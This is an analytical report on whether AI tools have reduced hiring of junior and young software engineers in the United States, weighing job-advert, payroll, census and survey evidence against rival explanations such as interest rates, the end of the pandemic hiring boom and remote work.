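Mid-level roles, which typically ask for two to four years' experience, lost the most ground on Indeed. Their share of technology adverts on the site fell by 7.7 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, while the senior share rose by about nine. The entry-level share fell by just over one point, which Indeed Hiring Lab points out still matters because the share was so small to begin with. Indeed counts an advert that asks for two years' experience as mid-level, but the Burning Glass Institute counts it as a job for beginners, so the two sets of figures may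 well reflect the same loss. If so, the engineers in the worst position include those with two or three years' experience who have just lost their first job, as well as new graduates.

### The recovery in developer adverts

Developer adverts are increasing again. In the United States they rose by almost 15% between the launch of the coding agent Claude Code in late February 2025 and June 2026, according to a second analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7%. There are still more than a quarter fewer developer adverts than before the pandemic. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), a data series on the St. Louis Fed's website that sets February 2020 at 100, stood at 72.1 on 1 May 2026, up from 67.4 on 5 December 2025.

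Senior roles supplied 71% of the increase in developer adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, which is why Indeed Hiring Lab calls the rebound senior and AI-fluent. But 71% is roughly their normal share, since they already made up about 69% of developer adverts in early 2026. If total adverts grew by 14%, senior ones grew by a little over 14% and the others by about 13%. So the recovery has not reversed the shift towards experience, but it doesn't seem to have pushed it much further.

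Adverts with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase, though some of these were also for senior roles. One likely title is "AI Engineer", which could mean building AI systems, connecting a company's products to another company's model, or doing ordinary development under a fashionable name. It isn't clear from the title whether a job requires AI fluency or the skills to build AI.

Technology companies may already have stopped adding jobs. In Rachitsky's data, engineering openings grew by 29% during 2024 and 15% during 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer openings than in March. Indeed's figures also cover banks, hospitals and manufacturers, and they stop in June, so the two sources don't necessarily conflict. Openings for technology recruiters have almost quadrupled since mid-2023, which is encouraging for engineers because firms usually hire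 recruiters before anyone else.

The rest of the American job market began to pick up in the autumn. Eastmoney's *美国职位发布数量回升 劳动力市场重现活跃迹象* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study by Glassdoor and Indeed, reports that nearly half of American metropolitan areas had more adverts in late September than a year earlier, compared with about a tenth at the start of 2026. Across all occupations, senior adverts had risen by 19.2% since January 2025, while junior and mid-level adverts had each fallen by about 4%, so the shift towards experienced workers is not limited to software.

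Outside the United States, the recovery is uneven. Between January 2025 and June 2026, developers' share of all job adverts rose in most of the large, developed economies that Indeed Hiring Lab tracked, most consistently in English-speaking countries, but not in Germany or France. Indeed's economists suggest that firms in English-speaking countries adopted coding agents sooner. Weak demand for German manufactured goods could explain Germany's figures equally well. A country's share can also rise because other adverts fell, as they did in the United States, and the international figures don't separate junior adverts from senior ones.

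### How often adverts mention AI

In April 2026, more than 47% of developer adverts on Indeed mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2024, 13.1% of adverts asked for skills on Lightcast's AI list. The two figures can't be compared directly because Indeed counts any mention of AI, while Lightcast counts particular skills.

An advert can mention AI because the company sells an AI product, wants someone to train models, expects its engineers to use a coding agent, or is warning applicants that software will read their CVs. Only the expectation that engineers use a coding agent has to do with AI fluency, so the 47% is an upper limit on the share of adverts that explicitly ask for it. The true figure could be far lower.

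Counting the adverts that name a tool such as Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code would come closer, but Indeed's figure doesn't separate those out. Such a count would still miss some adverts, because tools come and go quickly and many employers would rather write "AI-assisted development" than name a product. A list drawn up in 2024, for example, would have missed Claude Code. Naming a tool also shows only that the employer wants people to use it, not whether the employer cares if they can check its output.

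Adverts can also understate the demand for AI fluency. The graduate recruiters NACE surveyed often left AI skills out of the descriptions of jobs that required them. And once every engineer uses AI, employers have as little reason to ask for it as for the ability to use a search engine, so a fall in the number of adverts that mention AI might mean that the requirement has become universal.

### Advertised pay

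Advertised pay has risen faster for senior developers than for entry-level ones. In the Burning Glass Institute's data, the median for senior developers rose 26%, from $137,000 in early 2022 to $173,000 in early 2026. The entry-level median rose 20% over the same period, from about $95,000 to $114,000, although it has fallen from a peak of about $118,000 in late 2025. The gap between the two widened from $42,000 to $59,000.

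American prices rose by roughly 15% over those four years. If the pay figures are not adjusted for inflation, seniors gained about 9% in buying power and beginners about 4%. Entry-level adverts are scarcer, but the employers still posting them have not cut pay by much, as they might have if beginners' work had almost no value to them. These employers may now want better-qualified beginners than they did in 2022, which would fit the rising experience requirements.

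Factors other than demand may have raised these medians. New York City, California and Washington state began to require employers to state pay in adverts in late 2022 and early 2023. Pay is high in these places, so adding their salaries to the data would have raised the median even if nobody's pay had changed. The senior median may also have risen because more senior adverts now ask for at least ten years' experience. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) describes growth in developers' advertised pay as volatile but trending upwards through December 2025.

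None of these figures shows how much AI fluency itself adds to pay. The usual estimate compares pay in adverts that mention AI with pay in those that don't, which can show a premium where none exists. Suppose large technology firms post 100 developer adverts at $180,000, of which 60 mention AI, and other firms post 100 at $120,000, of which 20 mention AI. Neither group pays more for AI skill, but the adverts that mention AI average $165,000 and the rest average $140,000, an apparent premium of 18%.

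Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing adverts from the same firm with the same title, location and experience requirement. They can't remove it, because a manager who asks for AI skill may also want a better engineer in ways the advert doesn't mention. In that case, adding AI tools to a CV would not earn an engineer the premium. The Dallas Fed's survey also gives little sign of a premium, since few Texas firms reported faster wage growth for employees whom AI had made more productive.

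## What payroll and government records show about young engineers

Payroll records show that American firms employ fewer software developers in their early twenties than they did in late 2022, and more over about 35. The fullest evidence comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, updated in August 2026 with data up to June. They describe how employment changed and do not claim to have measured AI's effect on it. Government statistics mostly show the same trend, but one large national survey shows a much smaller change.

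### The payroll sample

ADP handles payroll for firms with a total of more than 26 million American employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only full-time workers under 70 at firms that have records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. That leaves between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month.

Using a fixed set of firms keeps the figures from jumping when ADP gains or loses a client, but it leaves out every firm that opened or closed during those years. A graduate who joined a startup founded in 2023, for example, isn't counted. Firms that survive tend to grow, so employment in the sample rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% rise in official national payroll figures. The sample also has very few firms with fewer than ten employees. If universities are right that more computing graduates now go to smaller firms, the sample misses some of their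 jobs.

About 30% of the records lack a job title. The researchers fill each gap with the same person's most recent earlier title or, if there is none, the next later one. With the gaps filled, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with 8% lower without filling.

Filling gaps in the records with later job titles may exaggerate the fall. A title recorded in 2023 can fill a gap in 2022, but no later record exists yet to fill a gap in June 2026, so the early months are more complete than the last ones. The same thing happens in less exposed occupations, so comparing the two groups should be more reliable than using either figure alone. Young workers' employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed ones however the researchers treated the gaps.

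### Ranking occupations by AI exposure

The main exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average for its tasks, so an occupation with four tasks that score 1, four that score 0.5 and two that score 0 has an exposure of about 0.6.

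Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by this score and divide them into five groups. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, computer programmers, customer service representatives, accountants and receptionists. The second most exposed fifth includes lawyers, graphic designers and many kinds of manager. Nurses and lorry drivers are in the middle, and cleaners, plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed fifth.

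The exposure score estimates how much faster AI could make someone's tasks, so a high score could mean that AI threatens the job or that it helps the person doing it. Chief executives are also in the most exposed fifth, although few firms have replaced theirs with AI. The scores stay the same throughout the study, and the ratings predate coding agents.

### How the 19% gap is calculated

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

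Young workers' jobs in the more exposed occupations fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations. The 19% is an accurate measure of harm only if jobs in software and accounting would otherwise have grown as fast as jobs in nursing, cleaning and warehouses.

In November 2022, about 57% of the sample's 22- to 25-year-olds worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment in those occupations then fell 11%, while it rose 10% in the rest. The fall reduced the age group's total employment by about 6% and the rise added about 4%, so the total fell by only about 2%. Employment grew in every older age group.

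Many people still quote the study's earlier figures of 13%, from data to July 2025, and 16%, from data to September 2025. Both came from a regression that compared occupations within the same firm, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales. The 19% comes from a simpler measure, so comparing it with the earlier figures makes the decline look faster than it was. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports 15% for July 2025 on the simpler measure, so the gap grew by four points in eleven months.

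The within-firm result has weakened since the first version. When the researchers applied their August 2025 rules to the corrected and extended data, the relative fall for the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers, was about 5%, roughly half of what they had reported and small enough to be due to chance. A version that includes more firms gives about 7%, which is less likely to be chance. The fall for the second most exposed fifth has weakened less, and is now 11% or 12%. The weaker result doesn't contradict the 19%, because a within-firm comparison ignores any jobs lost when firms that employ many young people in exposed occupations shrink. But it makes it more plausible that those firms were struggling for reasons other than AI.

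### Hiring, automation and pay

Across all ages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that AI is causing mass job losses. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew about 4%, slightly less than the 6% for the whole sample. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew about 10%. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

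The number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell because firms hired fewer of them. Departures became less common in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. If firms were dismissing young people because of AI, departures should have risen in those occupations.

Headcount in a narrow age group can fall quickly without any dismissals because workers age out of it. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers aged 22 to 25. In a year, about 25 of them turn 26 and perhaps 15 more leave, so the firm has to hire 40 people in that age range to keep the group the same size. If it hires 36, the group shrinks by 4% even though nobody was dismissed. The researchers checked whether more young workers than usual were moving into the next age group or switching between exposed and unexposed occupations, and found little change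 in either.

The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* similarly found that young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, as new graduates do. Layoffs and longer job searches among unemployed people contributed less.

To test whether the type of AI use matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's estimates of what people do with Claude in each occupation. Anthropic counts a conversation as automating if the user hands over a whole task, or keeps sending back error messages until the result works. It counts one as complementary if the user refines a draft with Claude, or asks it to explain something or check their work.

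Young workers' employment growth was lower in occupations where more of the AI use was automating. Each additional standard deviation of automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. The difference was close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with growth about 2 points faster for workers aged 41 to 49.

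The age pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' tasks, but the classification has problems, particularly for software. Anthropic's example of an automating conversation is a person who asks for help with a Python script and comes back with a new error. Programmers do this routinely, whether or not their employer needs fewer of them. Claude also classifies the conversations, and many of its users are students or hobbyists.

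Base pay, adjusted for inflation, changed little with exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits was not obviously related to exposure. But ADP's base pay figures exclude bonuses and company shares, which make up much of an engineer's pay at a large technology firm.

Software developers are a slight exception, as base pay for those aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later narrowed. This may reflect a change in who was hired rather than young developers becoming more valuable. If a firm used to hire one graduate at $80,000 and another at $120,000, and now fills only the second job, its average starting salary rises from $100,000 to $120,000 even though neither job pays more.

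### Software developers by age

The 19% gap covers all exposed occupations, not software alone. Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the study's regression results, which means young people in other exposed jobs, such as customer service, did about as badly.

The clearest figure for developers comes from slides that Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented in January 2026, which show 20% fewer developers aged 22 to 25 in September 2025 than in late 2022. This is a plain fall in headcount, so the matching figure for all exposed occupations is the 11%, not the 19%. The two figures have different end dates, and the researchers have since changed how they handle missing job titles, but employment appears to have fallen considerably more among young developers than among young workers in exposed jobs generally.

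The researchers' lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates its *Canaries dashboard* every month. The October 2026 update confirmed the pattern for developers, with large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest. The pattern looks similar for customer service workers, but employment of home health aides grew fastest among the youngest.

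The decline has not slowed. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by an average of 4.5% a year among women aged 22 to 25 and 2.5% among men of the same age. Over the latest year, it fell by 5.4% for women and 3.1% for men. The lab attributes most of the difference between men and women to the jobs they do, since 44% of women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth, compared with 32% of men.

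The fall also varies by region. In the most exposed fifth, young workers' employment fell about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The West includes Silicon Valley and Seattle, where firms adopted AI early, but technology firms there had also hired most heavily during the pandemic, so the regional figures fit either explanation.

### What age shows about experience

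Payroll records show age but not experience, though for most engineers the difference is small. Someone who finishes a degree at 22 has zero to three years' experience while in the 22 to 25 group, which closely matches the adverts that Westby and colleagues call junior.

Age doesn't always match experience. A 35-year-old nurse who retrains as a programmer is a beginner, and so is a 27-year-old with a new doctorate, but the study counts both among older workers. A 25-year-old who has written commercial software since leaving school counts as young despite seven years' experience. The study therefore can't show whether employers have become less willing to hire career changers.

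Changes in education can also look like changes in hiring. If more graduates respond to a bad job market by taking a master's degree, fewer people aged 22 to 25 will have jobs, even if firms hire just as many beginners a year or two later. Only part of that drop in employment would then be a permanent loss to the profession.

The people in each age group also change over time. Someone who was 25 in November 2022 was 28 or 29 by June 2026 and had moved into the next group. A 20% fall in young developers therefore means there are 20% fewer developers in their early twenties now than in 2022. It doesn't mean that one in five of the young developers of 2022 lost their jobs.

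As these smaller groups age, the shortage should move into older age brackets. Part of the modest decline among developers in their late twenties may already reflect the smaller group hired during the 2023 slump.

### National surveys

The US Census Bureau's monthly Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households but includes only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. If the true average is 35, chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about six people, or 17%. A real 20% fall in young developers would therefore be hard to see from one month to the next, and an apparent fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

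The larger American Community Survey has enough respondents to compare groups of occupations, but its latest data are for 2024. To compare it with the payroll sample, Brynjolfsson and colleagues took young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations in each dataset and subtracted the growth in the least exposed fifth. A negative number means that young workers' employment growth was lower in the most exposed occupations.

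| Industry group, workers aged 22–25, 2022 to 2024 | Payroll sample (points) | American Community Survey, full-time employees (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −1.9 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
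| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |

Across all industries, the survey's gap is about a seventh of the payroll gap and is too small to distinguish from zero. Using the payroll figures to describe all young Americans probably overstates the problem.

The data look more reliable for engineers, because the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, which include most software firms and many other employers of developers. The survey's margin of error there runs from 7 to 35 points, so the close match is partly luck, but the gap is clearly negative. The group also includes lawyers, consultants and bank staff, so the result isn't specific to software.

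Most of the disagreement between the survey and the payroll data comes from education, health and public administration. In the survey, young people in exposed jobs in those industries did much better than those in unexposed ones, but the payroll data show the reverse. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration before it published the 2024 data, which altered the weight given to each respondent. Counting all respondents equally cuts the difference in those industries by about half and widens the survey's overall gap from 1.9 points to 4.2, which is still less than a third of the payroll gap.

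### Census records of hiring

Census Bureau records that link employees to their employers avoid the problem of small samples. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used them to follow workers aged 22 to 24. The records don't include occupations, so Tucker scored combinations of industry and state, such as software publishing in Texas, by how exposed to AI their jobs tend to be. Employment of young workers fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and stayed stable in less exposed industries. The simple payroll measure had reached 15% at about the same time.

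Industry is a crude substitute for occupation, since a developer at a hospital is counted in the hospital industry and a cleaner at a software company is counted in software. This tends to blur the difference between exposed and unexposed workers, so Tucker's smaller number supports the payroll figures more strongly than it appears to.

Tucker also attributes the fall mainly to a drop in hiring that began immediately after ChatGPT's release. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young workers to divide by, so reporting the recovery alone would be misleading. For example, a firm that hires 40 people a year for a group of 100 has a hiring rate of 40%. If the group shrinks to 88 and the firm hires 35, the rate is still about 40%, but there are five fewer jobs for graduates each year.

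As with junior adverts, the immediate timing fits poorly with the idea that AI was responsible. Tucker also found some evidence that trends in young workers' employment had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The census records make it hard to doubt that the fall happened, whether the best explanation is AI, interest rates, remote work or changes in education.

### Programmers and developers in the official counts

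The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats "computer programmers" and "software developers" as separate occupations, though most people use the terms interchangeably. In its definitions, programmers mainly write and test code to a design, while developers also work out what the software should do and how to build it. This is why headlines can sometimes correctly report that the number of American programmers is collapsing while official statistics also show software jobs growing.

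The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, according to officeblues, a site that republishes its data. That was about 2% more than a year earlier. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives 1,905,400 jobs for 2025, but that figure includes software testers and comes from a different set of estimates. The Bureau expects this combined group to grow by 10%, or 185,400 jobs, between 2025 and 2035.

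Programmers are a much smaller occupation. Their number fell from more than 200,000 in 2019 to roughly 120,000 in 2024, so the decline began well before ChatGPT. The Bureau expects it to fall another 7.3% by 2035, with about 4,400 openings a year, according to Wagedex, another site that republishes official data. That is a loss of fewer than 10,000 jobs, about a twentieth of the gain the Bureau expects among developers and testers.

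Some of the decline in programmers is probably only a change in job titles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some programmers become software developers as they gain experience. If a firm gives ten programmers a developer title and some design work, the official count of programmers falls by ten and that of developers rises by ten, even though nobody was hired or let go. Part of the decline is probably also real, because writing code to someone else's design is easier to automate or send abroad than deciding what to build. The official totals can't show how much of the decline is due to each.

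The total number of developers can also grow while the number of beginners falls. If developers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7.4% of all developers, as their age group does in the whole payroll sample, a 20% fall in their number reduces the total by only about 1.5%. Hiring a fairly small number of older developers would more than make up for that. The Bureau's profile lists a bachelor's degree and no previous work experience as the typical requirements for the occupation, although job adverts may ask for more.

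### Unemployment among computing graduates

Unemployment among recent graduates in computer science is about 7%, compared with 5.6% for recent graduates in all subjects. *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) reports these figures from the New York Fed, which cover people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Computer engineering had a rate of 7.8%, just behind anthropology, which had the highest of the 73 subjects at 7.9%. The rate for all adults was 4.2%.

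Although the news stories appeared in 2026, these rates come from 2024 census data and describe the job market before coding agents came into wide use. They are slightly higher than the rates in the previous year's edition, which were 6.1% for computer science and 7.5% for computer engineering. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* discusses that earlier edition. Each subject's figure is based on a limited number of respondents, so small changes and exact rankings mean little.

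An unemployment rate of 7% means that 93 of every 100 computer science graduates who have or want a job are employed. That is only one or two fewer than among graduates in general, but it shocked students who chose the subject because it seemed safe.

The unemployment rate doesn't show what kind of job people have. A graduate who works in a café while applying elsewhere counts as employed, while one who lives on savings and applies only for software jobs counts as unemployed. The New York Fed also measures underemployment, the share of employed graduates in jobs that don't usually need a degree. In 17 subjects, more than half of recent graduates were underemployed in 2024, according to Skinner. Computing has usually had one of the lowest underemployment rates. So although philosophy graduates are more likely than computer science graduates to have a job, they may be less likely to have one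 that usually needs a degree.

More recent figures exist only for new graduates as a whole. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* puts their unemployment rate at about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and their underemployment rate at 41.5%. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, calculates that unemployment among new graduates has risen by 1.6 percentage points in three years.

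The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over those three years among young people without degrees, even though they are much less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations. The institute also found that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. Only about one young graduate in ten works in the technology industry, where employment has fallen by 0.7% since 2023. Unemployment among all graduates is therefore a poor guide to what has happened to young engineers, whose numbers in the payroll records have fallen far more than total employment in the technology industry.

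## Whether AI or something else caused the fall in junior hiring

Job adverts, payroll records and census records all show that American employers hire fewer young engineers than in 2022, but not why. AI tools reached firms just as interest rates rose, the pandemic hiring boom ended, a tax change made developers more expensive to employ, and working from home became permanent in many offices. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which American share prices rise more than 70% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while job openings fall more than 30%. The timing makes AI look like the cause, but interest rates had already been rising for eight months, and openings would probably have fallen anyway.

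Each possible cause predicts something slightly different, which gives researchers a way to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | When junior openings should fall | Whose openings | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | From 2023, and further as tools improve | Beginners in jobs AI can do | Wherever firms use AI |
| Higher interest rates | From spring 2022, easing once rates fall | New recruits of all kinds | Most rich countries |
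| End of the pandemic boom | From 2022, until hiring is back to normal | Technology workers of all ages | Wherever technology firms over-hired |
| US tax change | From 2022, easing after mid-2025 | Developers and researchers of all ages | United States only |
| Work moving abroad | Gradually | Workers whose jobs people abroad could do | High-wage countries, with gains in cheaper ones |
| Remote work | After 2021, for as long as remote work lasts | Beginners in jobs people do from home | Wherever remote work stayed common |
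| Disrupted schooling | As pandemic students graduate | New graduates | Wherever schools closed for long |

Nearly all of these explanations predict a fall in hiring of junior developers in California, so the useful evidence comes from groups for which their predictions differ. Examples are receptionists, whose work AI can do but who can't work from home, and Danish graduates, whom American tax law doesn't affect.

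### The payroll gap after adjusting for rival causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other possible causes using their payroll records, which show a 19% shortfall among young workers in AI-exposed jobs. For each occupation, they calculated the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026, then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. They repeated the comparison while adjusting for other differences between occupations, which should shrink the gap if one of those differences had caused it.

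| Adjusted for | Gap, firms with records since 2018 (points) | Gap, firms with records since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

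Of the three adjustments, only the one for education makes much difference. It removes half of the gap in one sample and more than two-thirds in the other. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Students who lost months of school or university to the pandemic may be less well prepared, so employers may be hiring fewer of them into every kind of graduate job, including the many that AI can partly do. In that case, the figure adjusted for degrees is the better one. But if AI replaces the knowledge that a degree teaches, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range.

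They also looked separately at occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Employment there fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so poor preparation for graduate work can't explain everything. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, which include most engineers, employment declined overall and AI exposure made much less difference. This weakens the case that AI is to blame for the decline among young engineers in particular, but it isn't conclusive, because hardly any graduate job has low AI exposure, which leaves little to compare software with.

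The gap remains when computer occupations are excluded, and also when technology firms are, though it is then slightly smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the pattern isn't specific to technology, which is fair for the whole economy but is little evidence about software itself. A bust in technology hiring could have reduced employment among young developers while AI, or something else, reduced it among young receptionists. Young developers' employment has fallen more than that of young people in exposed jobs generally, so some additional cause may well be affecting software.

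### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and investors less patient with companies that promise profits years from now, as many software companies do.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make the fullest case for blaming interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has a stake in the answer. They used 238 million American job adverts collected by Lightcast and found that adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared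 with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. Adverts for exposed jobs also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason, so these occupations may simply do badly whenever firms become cautious.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds replace those who turn 26. Older groups don't shrink, because younger colleagues age into them.

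The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy. Firms are hiring and dismissing few people, which suits those who already have jobs and hurts those looking for a first one. According to Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, employment rates of young adults at every level of education have grown more slowly than those of other workers, so something broader than AI is evidently holding young people back. Another St. Louis Fed analysis, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes 45% of the fall in young workers' employment rate and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate to "AI job demand", leaving more than half of each to other causes.

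A general slowdown doesn't explain why young workers' employment grew by about 10% in the less exposed occupations. Interest rates could explain the gap between more and less exposed occupations only if the more exposed ones were unusually sensitive to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a published measure of how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes and found that AI-exposed jobs were less sensitive on average, while construction was among the most sensitive. This is why adjusting for interest rates left the gap almost unchanged.

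However, that measure is a poor guide to software because it is based on interest-rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that it is less detailed than the AI scores and doesn't separate young workers from older ones. A measure based on effects such as builders losing work when mortgages get expensive could easily miss startups losing developers when investors stop funding them.

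The pandemic boom shows up more clearly in the payroll records. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to their employment in the least exposed jobs. By November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, it had lost those 13 points, and it has since fallen about 17 points further. If the boom were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped around then, but it continued for more than three years. Firms that had hired too many people could have cut back below their old level for a while, but three years is a long time for such a correction to last.

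### The timing dispute

Iscenko and Curto Millet's strongest objection to the AI explanation is that much of the fall came too early. Almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers up to late 2025 had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build the model behind ChatGPT into their software until March 2023, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which has the security guarantees that large companies want, came out that August. In a Census Bureau survey from the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of large businesses were using AI to produce goods or services, so it is hard to believe that firms across the country had already reorganised their work around it by June.

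This objection is weakest in software, because programmers could paste code into ChatGPT without a corporate contract and GitHub's Copilot was already on sale. But Westby and colleagues found that junior developer adverts began to fall relative to senior ones almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and few managers can have rethought their teams within weeks.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors for work they expected AI to do soon, because not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, but companies can also talk about AI to raise their share price. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their data can't test the idea directly. They add that if firms overestimated what AI would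 soon be able to do, the fall in junior hiring may turn out to be temporary.

Other evidence suggests a later start. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' within-firm comparison, the fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They wrote in February 2026 that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier falls. The corrected data they published in August considerably weakened the within-firm result, so the 2024 date is now less certain. Wang and colleagues found that job adverts shifted away from AI-exposed work after the third quarter of 2023, and note that ChatGPT Enterprise had just launched.

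Much of the dispute comes from treating several falls as one. Adverts for all kinds of jobs exposed to AI began to fall in spring 2022, which AI can't explain. Junior developer adverts fell behind senior ones from the end of 2022, which AI could explain only if firms were acting on what they expected it to do. Young workers' employment within firms fell later still, and AI is a much more plausible cause of that fall.

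Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main reply is that the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because headcount takes years to adjust to a change in hiring. Suppose firms cut hiring of 22-year-olds by a fifth at the end of 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI, and never reversed the cut. Each year a smaller group of 22-year-olds would replace a full-sized group of 25-year-olds. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 would be down 5% after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four, and would then stop falling. A single lasting cut would therefore widen the gap steadily for three and a half years.

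The widening does show that firms didn't restore junior hiring when interest rates came down. But rates were still well above their 2021 level, so they could still explain the fall. The next two years of payroll data should help settle this. If firms made a one-off cut that was complete by the end of 2023, the decline should stop by the end of 2027. If it continues beyond that, firms must have gone on cutting, and neither the rate rises nor the hiring boom would be a good explanation.

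### Remote work

Working from home spread in much the same jobs as AI, and at about the right time to explain the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have mistaken its effects for those of AI.

Hiring a junior is partly an investment in a future senior, and training one takes senior engineers' time. Remote work can slow supervision and make learning worse, which reduces the value of hiring a junior without changing the value of hiring a senior. Lambert and Schindler cite good evidence of this from Emanuel and colleagues, who found that working near coworkers increased the feedback software engineers received by 18.3% and improved their code, with the largest gains among younger and newer staff.

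Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires, taken from online CVs, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation on AI exposure and on remote work. Each score, tested alone, predicted the fall in junior hiring. By 2025, the junior share of new hires was about five percentage points lower in occupations that scored two standard deviations higher, which for remote work is roughly the gap between carpenters and financial analysts. When they tested both scores together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

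The two scores are hard to separate, because occupations that rank high on one tend to rank high on the other (the rank correlation is 0.77). Software developers are near the top of both lists. Comparing developers with carpenters therefore cannot show which of the two factors harmed junior developers, even with millions of adverts.

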